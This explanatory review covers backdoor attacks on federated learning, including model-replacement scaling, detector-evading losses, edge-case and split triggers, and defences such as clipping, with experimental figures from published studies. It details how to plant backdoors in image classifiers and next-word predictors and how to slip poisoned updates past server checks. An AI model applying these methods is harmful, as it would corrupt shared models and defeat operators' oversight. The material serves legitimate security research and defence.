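# Backdoor attacks in federated learning, from image classifiers to multimodal models tuned by prompts

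## How federated learning works and what a backdoor in it is

Federated learning is a way of training one machine learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. Each participant, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which merges the results into a new shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed the method for mobile phones, which hold plenty of text and photos that would help train a keyboard or photo app but are too private or too large to upload. Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and the Chinese bank WeBank had already adopted it when *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) examined how vulnerable such systems are to sabotage.

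Federated learning protects privacy by keeping clients' data from the server, but this also leaves the server's operator with few ways to check how a client trained its copy of the model. A malicious client can exploit this to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when a particular trigger is present, while the model still handles ordinary inputs normally.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks some of the clients, usually at random, and sends them the current model. Each of them trains it for a few passes over its own data and sends back an update, meaning the change it has made to the model's weights. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the shared model, and the next round begins. McMahan and colleagues named this rule Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated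 Learning*, write it as

G(t+1) = G(t) + (η/n) Σ (Lᵢ − G(t))

G(t) is the shared model at round t, and Lᵢ is client i's model after local training, so Lᵢ − G(t) is that client's update. The sum runs over the m clients that take part in the round, and n is the total number of clients in the system. The global learning rate η scales the change to the shared model. If η equals n/m, the new shared model is the average of the m local models.

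Suppose a model has a single weight and three clients all take part, so that n = m = 3, and let η = 1. The shared weight starts at 0.50. After local training the clients hold 0.56, 0.47 and 0.62, so their updates are +0.06, −0.03 and +0.12. The average update is 0.05, which makes the new shared weight 0.55. McMahan and colleagues weight each client by its share of the training examples instead of equally. If the third client held 400 examples and the others 100 each, its update would count for two thirds of the average and the new weight would be 0.585.

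In practice, the global model often changes more slowly. In the image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 10 of 100 clients took part in each round and η was 1, so the server divided every update by 100. This division nearly eliminates a lone attacker's change unless the attacker scales it up beforehand.

Whether averaging separately trained neural networks gives a useful model can depend on their starting weights. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit recognisers on separate sets of 600 images. The average of the two networks was bad when they had started from different random weights, but it fitted the full training set better than either network alone when they had started from the same weights. FedAvg meets this condition because every round starts from one shared model.

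Most systems still use plain averaging. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared fourteen federated learning platforms from industry and universities and found that only three offered an aggregation rule meant to withstand malicious updates. Some platforms add secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any single one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues relied on this to argue that a server cannot screen out a poisoned update. Chen and colleagues object that more than half of the industrial platforms do not use secure aggregation.

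### Where the idea of a backdoor comes from

Backdoor attacks were studied before they were applied to federated learning. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays an outside company to train a neural network. A dishonest trainer wants the network to do well on the customer's own validation data, so that the customer doesn't reject it, but to go wrong whenever the trigger appears.

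Gu and colleagues copied some of the training images, put a small mark on the copies, changed their labels to the class they wanted (the target class) and trained the network on both the originals and the copies. For handwritten digits, one bright pixel in a corner was enough. The network gave the attacker's label to marked digits with an error rate of at most 0.09%, while its error on ordinary digits rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points. A detector for American traffic signs, trained the same way, classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square on them as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained only on clean images. Gu and colleagues then stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

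Bagdasaryan and colleagues brought backdoors to federated learning and showed that the trigger can be an ordinary feature of a scene. One of their image classifiers labelled cars with racing stripes as birds, so nobody has to edit a photograph to set off the backdoor. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, still states in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that backdoor attacks require control of both the training data and the test data, which is true of the Post-it note but not of the racing stripes.

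A backdoor attacker wants to control the model's output on particular inputs, while an untargeted attacker only wants to make the model worse. *FAROS* (2026) describes untargeted attacks as stopping a model from converging or lowering its overall performance, and backdoors as producing one specified error on inputs with the trigger. Another common distinction, that an operator will notice a drop in accuracy but not a backdoor, holds only for large drops. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an operator whose model reaches 80% may never learn that it would have reached 85% without the attack.

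Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model trained without tampering misclassifies them. Gu and colleagues describe them as bugs in non-malicious models. According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an adversarial example exploits the boundaries a model has drawn between its classes, whereas a backdoor attack moves those boundaries. A universal adversarial perturbation, which is a single pattern that causes errors on many different images, resembles a backdoor trigger, but testing the pattern on an unpoisoned model can distinguish the two. Gu and colleagues ran this control in one of their traffic-sign experiments. The trigger, a yellow square, lowered the unpoisoned detector's average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0% and the backdoored detector's to 1.3%, so the poisoning caused most of the damage.

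Bagdasaryan and colleagues call backdoors based on pixel patterns strictly weaker than adversarial examples. Both require the attacker to edit the input, but an adversarial example achieves the same result without any poisoning.

### What the attacker controls

In the threat model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an attacker who has taken over a client can change its data, its training procedure and the weights it submits, and can change them differently in each round. The attacker cannot change the server's aggregation rule or how honest clients train. Many attacks assume less control than this, and the most important distinction is whether the attacker can change only the client's training data or also the update it sends to the server.

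In data poisoning, the attacker alters only the client's training data, and the client's intact software computes its update from that data in the normal way. In model poisoning, the attacker breaks into the device and writes the update directly. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes this kind of attack as new with federated learning. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate the extra power it gives the attacker with the function max(x, y). Its gradient with respect to either variable is always 0 or 1, whatever the data, so a model poisoner can send a gradient of 50 that no poisoned dataset could produce.

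Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared model poisoning with data poisoning on a next-word predictor with about 80,000 participants. With model poisoning, 8 participants were enough to make the model produce the attacker's word half the time. Data poisoning took at least fifty times as many. The paper's introduction gives the number as 400, while its results section gives it as 2.5% of all participants, or about 2,000.

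Model poisoning is also harder to arrange, because the attacker needs deep access to each device. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic limit at around 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. On a keyboard app with a billion installations, that still means a million phones for data poisoning and a hundred thousand for model poisoning. Some well-known attacks on accuracy assumed 25%, which would mean 250 million phones. Chen and colleagues accept 1% to 10% as practical, which is far higher than Shejwalkar and colleagues' limits, though in a simulation with 100 clients a single attacker already makes up 1%. Federations of banks or hospitals, by contrast, have at most about a hundred members, who all take part in every round, and Shejwalkar and colleagues expect contracts and professionally maintained software to keep most attackers out.

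An attacker's clients take part in a training round only if the server selects them. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a server picks 10 of 100 clients at random, an attacker must control 71 clients to have a 99% chance of getting at least 4 of them picked. The chance that a particular client is picked in five given consecutive rounds is 0.001%. Yet many experiments place a fixed number of attackers in every round. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed nineteen studies of backdoors that several clients plant together, and found that most report how many clients the attacker controls but not how many took part. They propose that studies report the attacker's full budget, including the malicious updates that reached the server, the poisoned examples used to produce them, and the weight those updates had in the average.

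The number of rounds an attack needs is part of the threat model. In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) contrast attackers who submit poisoned updates over many rounds with attackers who try to replace the model in a single attempt near the end of training, and they consider the single attempt less realistic. Bagdasaryan and colleagues would answer that a vulnerability is dangerous even if it works only some of the time. An attacker can wait because deployed models keep training.

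### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Researchers measure the outcome of an attack with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR), which some papers call backdoor accuracy, is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Lian and colleagues exclude inputs that already belong to the target class from the ASR, because classifying them correctly would count as a success for the attacker.

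Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes, and the target class is "bird". The attack success rate (ASR) is measured on the 900 non-bird images, with the trigger added to each.

| Model | Ordinary images correct, of 1,000 | Clean accuracy | Triggered non-birds labelled "bird", of 900 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 900 | 90% | 9 | 1% |
| Backdoored | 890 | 89% | 855 | 95% |
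| Broken, labels everything "bird" | 100 | 10% | 900 | 100% |

Evaluating a backdoor requires both clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). A backdoored model can have about the same clean accuracy as an honest one, and a broken model that assigns every input to the target class would get the highest ASR even though any operator would reject it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues came close to this second case when they trained a pixel-pattern backdoor. The attacker's model labelled most inputs as birds unless they also trained it on a large set of ordinary images (20,000). ASR can also mislead when the test images include members of the target class. In their experiments, a data-poisoning attack that had failed completely still scored 10%, because a tenth of the images really were birds.

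Clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) both fluctuate from round to round, so a figure from the last round alone may be unusually high. Chen and colleagues therefore report the mean and spread of the ASR over the last tenth of the rounds, along with clean accuracy over the same rounds. Persistence, meaning how long the backdoor survives after the attacker stops taking part, needs a separate measurement.

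### Clients whose data differ

The way data are distributed across clients affects nearly every result on attacks and defences. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every sample is drawn independently from the same distribution. Client data are usually non-IID; for example, one person photographs dogs and another photographs receipts. Experimenters imitate this by dividing a public dataset unevenly. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, gave each client a random mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of proportions that add up to one. A parameter α controls how uneven the division is: with a very large α all clients have the same mix, and as α approaches zero each client holds a single class.

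One experiment divided CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 images each. Five clients trained in each round, each making one pass over its own data. As the mix of classes differed more from client to client, the accuracy of FedAvg fell to around 35%, compared with 86.0% for training on the pooled data.

Values of α from different papers are not always comparable. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) treats α = 0.5 as severe heterogeneity, but its formula gives every class the full value of α, whereas Hsu and colleagues (2019) divide α among the classes. With ten equally common classes and α = 0.5, two random images from one client belong to the same class about 25% of the time under the 2026 formula and about 70% of the time under the 2019 formula. The figure would be 10% if all clients had the same mix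 of classes.

Uneven data across clients make an attacker's updates harder to detect, because honest clients with unusual data also send unusual updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that a server has to accept such updates, since the purpose of federated learning is to learn from varied users. A server that discards updates far from the median may exclude honest clients whose data are atypical, a problem that *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* also raises.

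Most of what researchers know about these attacks comes from studying models whose weights the clients all train and share. Newer systems, such as those in *SABRE-FL* (2025), *BadPromptFL* (2025) and *ShadowFPT* (2026), freeze a large pretrained model like CLIP, which matches images with text. Clients share only a small prompt vector that adapts the model to a task. Which of the older conclusions still hold when clients send only that vector?

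## Model replacement: scaling one update to survive the average

A single client that only poisons its training data barely affects the shared model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this the naive approach. Averaging with the honest clients' updates cancels most of the attacker's contribution, and honest training in later rounds erases the rest. For the attack to work, the server must pick the attacker often, and even then the backdoor builds up slowly.

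In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) tested how strong this dilution is. They trained a classifier of clothing images across ten clients and added 1,000 copies of one mislabelled image to one client's roughly 6,000 images. The shared model did not adopt the wrong label.

Model replacement gets round the dilution. The attacker multiplies its change before sending it, so that the right amount is left after averaging.

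### Solving the averaging formula for one update

Suppose the attacker has trained a model X that handles ordinary inputs well and also contains the backdoor. It wants the next shared model to be X. With G for the current shared model, the FedAvg formula becomes

X = G + (η/n) Σ (Lᵢ − G)

The attacker controls only one term of the sum, its own update. Multiplying by n/η and moving the honest clients' terms to the other side gives

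attacker's update = (n/η)(X − G) − (sum of the honest updates)

The attacker cannot see the honest updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that they add up to roughly zero once the model is close to convergence, because by then the clients pull the weights in different directions. Without that sum, the model the attacker has to submit is

γ(X − G) + G, where γ = n/η

The server's averaging divides the attacker's change by γ, which undoes the multiplication and leaves X.

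With ten clients all taking part and η = 1, γ is 10. The shared model has a single weight of 0.50, and the attacker wants it to be 0.80. If the attacker sent 0.80, its update of 0.30 would count for a tenth and the weight would move to 0.53. Instead it sends 10 × (0.80 − 0.50) + 0.50 = 3.50. Its update is now 3.00, a tenth of which is 0.30, so the new weight is 0.80. This assumes that the nine honest updates cancel out. If each were −0.02, the new weight would be 0.782.

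The server can weaken the attack by clipping, which shrinks any update above a set limit down to that limit. With a limit of 0.30, the attacker's update of 3.00 shrinks to 0.30, and one round moves the weight by only 0.03, the same as without scaling. The attacker would need ten such rounds to bring the weight to 0.80, if honest clients did not pull it back in the meantime.

The assumption that honest updates cancel out does not always hold. In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found that they did not cancel in experiments where every client took part in every round. They replaced γ with a factor tuned between 1 and the number of clients. This factor had to be larger when the clients' data were more alike.

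The attack works with an approximate γ. An attacker who does not know n or η can raise γ round by round and check whether the shared model has learned the backdoor. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests on a next-word predictor, the exact value of 100 gave 100% backdoor accuracy, smaller values still gave high accuracy, and larger ones did not break the model.

The required scaling factor also depends on how the server weights its clients. If it weights them by number of training examples, a client that claims to hold more data needs less scaling. For this reason, *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, gives all clients equal weight.

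### One round on CIFAR-10 and Reddit

For their image experiments, Bagdasaryan and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9 and trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier. The attacker wanted the model to label cars with a chosen feature as birds. It tried three features that already occur in the dataset: green paint (30 images), racing stripes (21 images) and a vertically striped wall behind the car (12 images). Only the attacker had training images with these features, and it mixed 20 of them into each batch of 64. It made six passes over its data, compared with two for honest clients, and used a lower learning rate to keep its backdoored model X close to the global model G. Because the server divided every update by 100, the attacker multiplied its own by 100.

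The server picked the attacker in only one round. Backdoor accuracy immediately jumped to almost 100%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. Data poisoning in a single round failed to plant the backdoor at all. The test was narrow, though, because Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured backdoor accuracy on 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of just three held-back car photographs per feature.

The text experiments treated 83,293 Reddit users as clients, with an average of 247 posts each, and trained a next-word predictor with 10 million weights. The server picked 100 users per round and used η = 800, which again makes γ about 100. The attacker wanted the model to complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". The attacker put the sentence at the end of its training sequences and computed the error only on the last word, so that training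 changed little else in the model. One scaled update again brought backdoor accuracy to nearly 100%. In another run, one update planted ten such sentences. The model completed each as the attacker wanted at least 90% of the time, and its accuracy on ordinary text fell by less than 1%.

An attacker who controls several clients is more likely to have one picked for a round. On CIFAR-10, model replacement with 1% of the clients did as well, on average over 100 rounds, as data poisoning with 20%. On Reddit, data poisoning needed at least 50 times as many clients as model replacement to do as well.

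*Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compares a one-round attack with and without scaling, using 24-pixel patterns as triggers. On handwritten digits (MNIST), the average ASR was 0.35% without scaling and 98.94% with a factor of 100. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it rose from 0.07% to 99.70%. The paper also reports 99.82% for both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, but the results for each of the eight triggers are identical on these two datasets, so one set is probably a copying error.

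An attacker can also overcome the average by taking part repeatedly. When Nguyen and colleagues had one attacker send unscaled updates in every round for 200 rounds, the average ASR reached 85.86% on CIFAR-10 and more than 94% on the other three datasets.

### Making the scaled update look ordinary

A server that can see individual updates should easily notice one that is a hundred times too large. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore developed constrain-and-scale, which trains the attacker's model to get past the server's detector. It changes the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, to

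L = w · L_class + (1 − w) · L_anomaly

L_class measures the model's errors on the attacker's mixture of ordinary and backdoor data, so it is low only if the model does well on both. L_anomaly is a penalty for looking unusual, such as the distance between the attacker's model and the current shared model. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of the backdoor relative to evading detection. The attacker trains with this loss, stops once the backdoor works, and then multiplies its change by γ. The method assumes the attacker knows which detector the server uses.

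A detector could compare each submitted model with the current shared model using cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction. Scaling makes the attacker's model stand out. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues used one minus the cosine similarity as L_anomaly, the attacker kept the similarity high and achieved better backdoor accuracy than by scaling less.

If the detector looks only at the size of an update, the attacker can use a simpler method, train-and-scale. It trains without the penalty and then scales its change as far as the server's limit S allows:

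γ = S / ‖X − G‖

Here ‖X − G‖ is the norm of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Several malicious clients can also split the change between them so each sends a smaller part. When attackers controlled 5 of the 100 clients in a round, their updates looked normal in size and the Reddit model still reached 50% backdoor accuracy.

The server could also reject models that do badly on ordinary test data, but in the CIFAR-10 experiment this would have excluded many honest clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran 100 rounds starting from a shared model with 91% accuracy, and 28 of the 100 clients at least once submitted a model with 10% accuracy, which is no better than guessing.

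### Boosting only the malicious part

Bhagoji and colleagues used the same idea for a narrower goal, making the shared model label one particular image of a sandal as a sneaker. Their attack has no trigger that works on other images, so it is a targeted misclassification and not a full backdoor, but averaging dilutes the malicious update in the same way. In their main experiment, ten clients with IID data took part in every round. The malicious client trained briefly on the sandal with the wrong label and multiplied the resulting update by ten, which they call explicit boosting. After three rounds, the shared model was 93% confident that the sandal was a sneaker, and it still learned to classify other images well.

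Bhagoji and colleagues then considered two checks a server might run. It could test whether an update on its own would give a model with normal accuracy, and it could compare the update's distance from the other updates with their distances from one another. The boosted update failed the first check in every round because the resulting model was always more than 10 percentage points less accurate than the shared model. They added two terms to the attacker's loss, one for errors on ordinary training data and one for the distance from the previous round's average honest update, and boosted only the part of the loss that concerned the sandal. This version passed the accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds.

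Alternating minimisation separates the two goals so that the attacker's update passes the checks more often. In each cycle, the attacker first trains on the sandal alone, boosts the resulting change and adds it to its model. It then takes ten training steps that only reduce the errors on ordinary data and the distance from honest updates. After ten cycles, it sends the result. The submitted model was about as accurate as the shared model, and the distances between its update and the honest ones overlapped with the honest updates' distances from one another.

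This disguise slowed the attack. After three rounds, the shared model was 34% confident in the wrong label, compared with 93% for plain boosting. The attacker could make up most of the difference by estimating the honest clients' updates. When it assumed their total would be the same as in the previous round, confidence after three rounds rose to 89%.

Each team criticises the other's method. Bhagoji and colleagues argue that replacing the whole model does not work before the model has converged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reply that boosting the malicious part makes the shared model forget the backdoor quickly, so the attacker has to take part in every round. They add that the method does not converge on large networks. Bhagoji and colleagues' main results do not resolve these objections, because they come from a small network and an attacker who was always present.

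### Norm clipping and weak noise

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested whether a simple defence would stop model replacement. They used EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits from 3,383 people with about 100 images each, and treated each writer as a client. The server picked 30 clients per round. The attacker's only goal was to make the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s. Unlike Bagdasaryan and colleagues, they let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s, which can repair the model after an attack.

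Before averaging, the server clipped each update by scaling it down to norm M if its norm was larger. Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew M. Because 30 clients shared each average, the attacker multiplied its update by about 30. To stay within the limit after that, it had to fit the backdoor into a change with a norm of at most M/30. To do this, it trained for a while, pulled the model back to within that distance of the shared model, and repeated.

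In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. With one attacker in every round, a limit of 3 stopped the attack and had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. At that limit, the attacker's change before boosting could have a norm of only 0.1. A limit of 5 was too loose on its own but worked better when the server also added a small amount of random noise to the weights. Sun and colleagues call this combination "weak" differential privacy. Their noise was too small to guarantee, as standard differential privacy does, that no single participant or record has much influence on the result.

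They present most of these results as graphs. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, report that the limit of 3 reduced backdoor accuracy from 89% to 5%. In their own EMNIST experiment, with 2,400 clients, 24 per round and one attacker, the two defences were less effective. Clipping reduced backdoor accuracy from 88% to 37%, and clipping with weak noise reduced it to 16%. When the server added enough noise for real differential privacy, backdoor accuracy fell to 6%, with a limited loss of ordinary accuracy.

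Even without a defence, the attack depended heavily on how many clients the attacker controlled. Sun and colleagues compared an attacker who controlled 3.3% of the clients, about one per round, with one who controlled 0.33%, about one every ten rounds. The attack became less effective as the share fell below 1%. It was also harder to plant a backdoor that covered more people's handwriting.

Clipping makes the number of attackers matter even more, because a small group can no longer compensate by scaling up its updates. If k of the m clients in a round are malicious and the server takes a plain average, they can move the shared model by at most k/m times the clipping limit. In the single-weight example, three attackers could move the weight by 0.09 per round, compared with 0.03 for one.

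Bagdasaryan and colleagues had also tested clipping, with less favourable results. In their Reddit experiment with 1,000 clients per round, the backdoor still worked if the attacker controlled at least 50 of them. Limits low enough to stop it also lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary text. A limit that stops some backdoors will let others through, because the size of the update the attacker needs depends on the backdoor. Making the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious" required an update with a norm of 53.3, compared with 37.3 for a more common word, "amazing", and 89.5 for a rare one, "palatable".

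The two results are compatible. On EMNIST, the attacker needed much larger updates than honest clients sent, so the server could set a limit between the two sizes. There may not be such a wide gap for a next-word predictor trained on thousands of different writers. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that their attacker was not the strongest possible. An attacker might do better by directly computing the most harmful update within the limit, or by planning over several rounds.

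### How realistic a one-round attack is

In the attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the attacker controls only its own client and can find the scaling factor γ by trial and error. Wehbi and colleagues doubt one-round attacks on the grounds that model replacement usually requires privileged access and precise control over the server's averaging, which overstates what the attacker needs.

Getting picked is a more serious obstacle. Sun and colleagues suggest that a system for mobile phones might have ten million or more clients and pick 100 to 1,000 per round. With ten million clients, the server would pick a particular phone once every 10,000 to 100,000 rounds on average. Common tasks converge in fewer than 10,000 rounds, according to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, so an attacker with one phone would probably not be picked until long after the model was in use.

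More phones would shorten the wait but cost money. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate about $25 to buy a phone, which the attacker must then break into. At that price, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to evade malware detection and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that someone with that much access could make money more directly, for example by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud.

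Clipping, by contrast, did not reduce accuracy in Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and no attack, where clipping and plain averaging both gave 86.6%. Their attack experiments used untargeted attacks, so they do not measure how well clipping works against backdoors.

Dao and colleagues tested that directly, with an attacker who controlled 10% of the clients and used a fixed pixel pattern as the trigger. In the one-round version, all malicious clients took part in the same round and scaled their updates. In the repeated version, which they consider more practical, the server picked clients at random for 300 rounds, and each malicious client sent a poisoned but unscaled update whenever it was picked. The table gives the average ASR over the last 30 rounds of the attack period.

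| Attack | Dataset | ASR with plain averaging | ASR with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, scaled | CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| One round, scaled | EMNIST | 87.6% | 0.5% |
| Repeated, unscaled | CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 48.9% |
| Repeated, unscaled | FEMNIST (handwriting, divided by writer) | 65.2% | 66.9% |

Clipping stopped the scaled attack almost completely but did little against the repeated one, because unscaled poisoned updates are about as large as honest ones. A limit high enough to leave honest updates unchanged also leaves the poisoned ones unchanged.

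## What sets the backdoor off: fixed, rare, split and optimised triggers

When a server clips updates, an attacker benefits from a backdoor that needs only a small change to the weights. The size of the change needed depends on both the trigger and the output the attacker wants.

### Fixed patterns and natural features

The simplest trigger is a fixed pattern, such as Gu and colleagues' bright corner pixel, stamped on relabelled training images. The model learns to treat the pattern as strong evidence for the target class, whatever else the image shows. However, people may notice the mark in a triggered image, and some defences search for it. Neural Cleanse, for example, reconstructs a small pattern that makes the model assign images of any class to a given class, then retrains the model to ignore that pattern.

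When the trigger is a natural feature, such as racing stripes on cars, the attacker changes only the labels, and the model learns an exception to a class it otherwise handles correctly. But honest clients may have similar photographs with the right labels, and training on these counteracts the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues kept such images away from honest clients, while Sun and colleagues, who had more success with clipping, did not.

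### Edge-case inputs

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, replied that the attacker should choose inputs that honest clients rarely have, which they call edge cases. A set of labelled examples is a p-edge-case set if each input has probability at most p under the natural data distribution, for some small p above zero. They exclude p = 0 because a defender can more easily detect inputs that lie outside the distribution.

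Honest training directly corrects a mistake only when some honest client has an example of it. If no honest client has a photograph of a Southwest Airlines plane, no honest update directly corrects the label "truck" for such planes. The operator's test set probably has no such planes either, so clean accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

Wang and colleagues tried this on five tasks. None of the original datasets contained the rare inputs.

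| Data | Clients (picked per round) | Rare inputs | Attacker's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 200 (10) | Southwest Airlines planes | "truck" |
| EMNIST digits | 3,383 (30) | 7s from Swedish church records | "1" |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 (10) | People in traditional Cretan costume | An unrelated class |
| Sentiment140 tweets | 1,948 (10) | Praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "negative" |
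| Reddit posts | 80,000 (100) | Sentences about Athens | A word that makes the sentence negative |

An attacker can estimate how rare an input is. Wang and colleagues ran ordinary digits through a trained network, recorded the outputs of its second-to-last layer and fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to them, with one Gaussian for each class. The mixture gives a probability density for any new image. The digits from the church records had far lower densities than ordinary test digits.

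The attacker also has to mix the rare inputs with ordinary data. On CIFAR-10, the attack was weak when the attacker's dataset contained few Southwest planes or only Southwest planes. It worked well when they made up more than half of a mixed dataset. Wang and colleagues think too few rare examples may explain why data poisoning had failed in earlier experiments.

They tested data poisoning and two forms of model poisoning. In the first form, the attacker keeps its update within the server's clipping limit without scaling it. In the second, the attacker also scales the update, but only up to that limit, as Sun and colleagues' attacker did.

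The backdoors worked when the attacker controlled 0.5% to 1% of the clients. Wang and colleagues then tested defences on three of the tasks with an attacker who took part in every tenth round. With carefully tuned limits, model poisoning succeeded against clipping, weak noise and three forms of robust aggregation. One of these, Krum, strengthened the attack because it keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. Whenever it selected the poisoned update, the attacker replaced the whole model without scaling. Data poisoning also worked against clipping, but on CIFAR-10 it failed against Krum because the poisoned updates were unusually large.

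To check that rarity was the reason, Wang and colleagues gave honest clients some of the rare inputs with correct labels. The attack weakened on all five tasks as the honest clients' share of these inputs grew from 0% to 50% to 90%, though at 50% it was still fairly strong. This largely reconciles the result with that of Sun and colleagues, because clipping works much better when honest clients can repair the damage between attacks.

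Krum defended successfully against data poisoning, but it also excluded honest clients with unusual data. When Wang and colleagues divided the photographs of Southwest planes among the attacker and ten honest clients, Krum never chose an update from any of the eleven. In another test, one honest client had 588 correctly labelled photographs of planes from WOW, another airline. Krum excluded this client along with the attacker, and the shared model did poorly on WOW planes. Adding more noise to the shared model also weakened the backdoor, but it reduced accuracy, more for Southwest planes than for ordinary ones.

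Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that a model with adversarial examples can always be given a backdoor by a limited change to its weights. Consider one layer of a fully connected network, with weights W. The attacker looks for new weights W′ that meet two conditions:

- For every ordinary input, the layer's output stays the same.
- For every edge-case input, the layer's output equals what the old weights would have produced for an adversarially altered version of that input.

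The later layers already misclassify the altered version, so they now misclassify the unaltered input as well. Both conditions are linear equations in W′ − W. If the layer's responses to all the inputs are linearly independent, the equations have a solution, and the smallest solution satisfies

‖W′ − W‖ ≤ ε√N / ρ

Here ε is the largest adversarial alteration needed, N is the number of edge-case inputs, and ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of the layer's responses. A small ρ means that the layer responds almost identically to some combinations of inputs. With ε = 0.1, N = 100 and ρ = 5, a change with a norm of at most 0.2 is enough, so a server that clips at a higher norm cannot rule out the backdoor. Wang and colleagues also derive a lower bound, which grows as the edge-case inputs come closer to ordinary ones, so rare inputs make the attack easier.

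The theorem requires the responses to be linearly independent, which is possible only if the layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, including all the ordinary ones. This is hard to satisfy because training sets often have tens of thousands of images. The theorem also proves only that suitable weights exist, not that a client can reach them through averaged updates. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem against relying on clipping.

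### Splitting the trigger among clients

An attacker who controls several clients can split the trigger among them. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) calls this the distributed backdoor attack. Its image trigger is four short bars near the top-left corner. Each of four malicious clients stamps just one bar on its training images and changes the labels, so no client trains on the full trigger. At test time, the attacker uses all four bars.

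The method also works on tabular data. In an experiment with loan records, the trigger was a set of altered feature values. Twenty rounds after the attack, the ASR was 85.72% when the trigger used features that mattered little for ordinary predictions, and 0% when it used important ones.

Xie and colleagues reported that splitting the trigger made the backdoor stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect. In one experiment on handwritten digits (MNIST), the ASR 50 rounds after the attack was 89% for the split trigger and 21% for a single attacker with the full trigger. They said the split attack is harder to detect because each client trains on only one piece of the trigger, so its update is closer to the honest ones. FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other, held the single attacker's ASR to 2.91% by round 30, while the split attack's reached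 91.55%.

The comparison was uneven, however. Xie and colleagues gave both attacks about the same number of trigger pixels but different numbers of attackers. In the MNIST experiment, the four clients sent scaled updates in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, while the single attacker sent one update in round 18.

Lian and colleagues found that none of the nineteen studies they reviewed had compared attackers using a split trigger with the same attackers using the full trigger, so they ran the comparison themselves, in 875 training runs. The main experiments had 100 clients with non-IID data (α = 0.5), and the server picked ten per round. The attack lasted 200 rounds, and 100 honest rounds followed. Every version used the same clients, data and sequence of selected clients. The table shows the average ASR over five repetitions on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18.

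| Attackers and trigger | ASR at the end of the attack | ASR 100 rounds later |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker, full trigger | 51.5% | 17.2% |
| Four attackers, full trigger | 87.0% | 53.2% |
| Four attackers, one piece each | 86.4% | 43.6% |

Adding attackers raised the ASR in every repetition of all 30 comparisons, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the ASR by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions were tuned equally.

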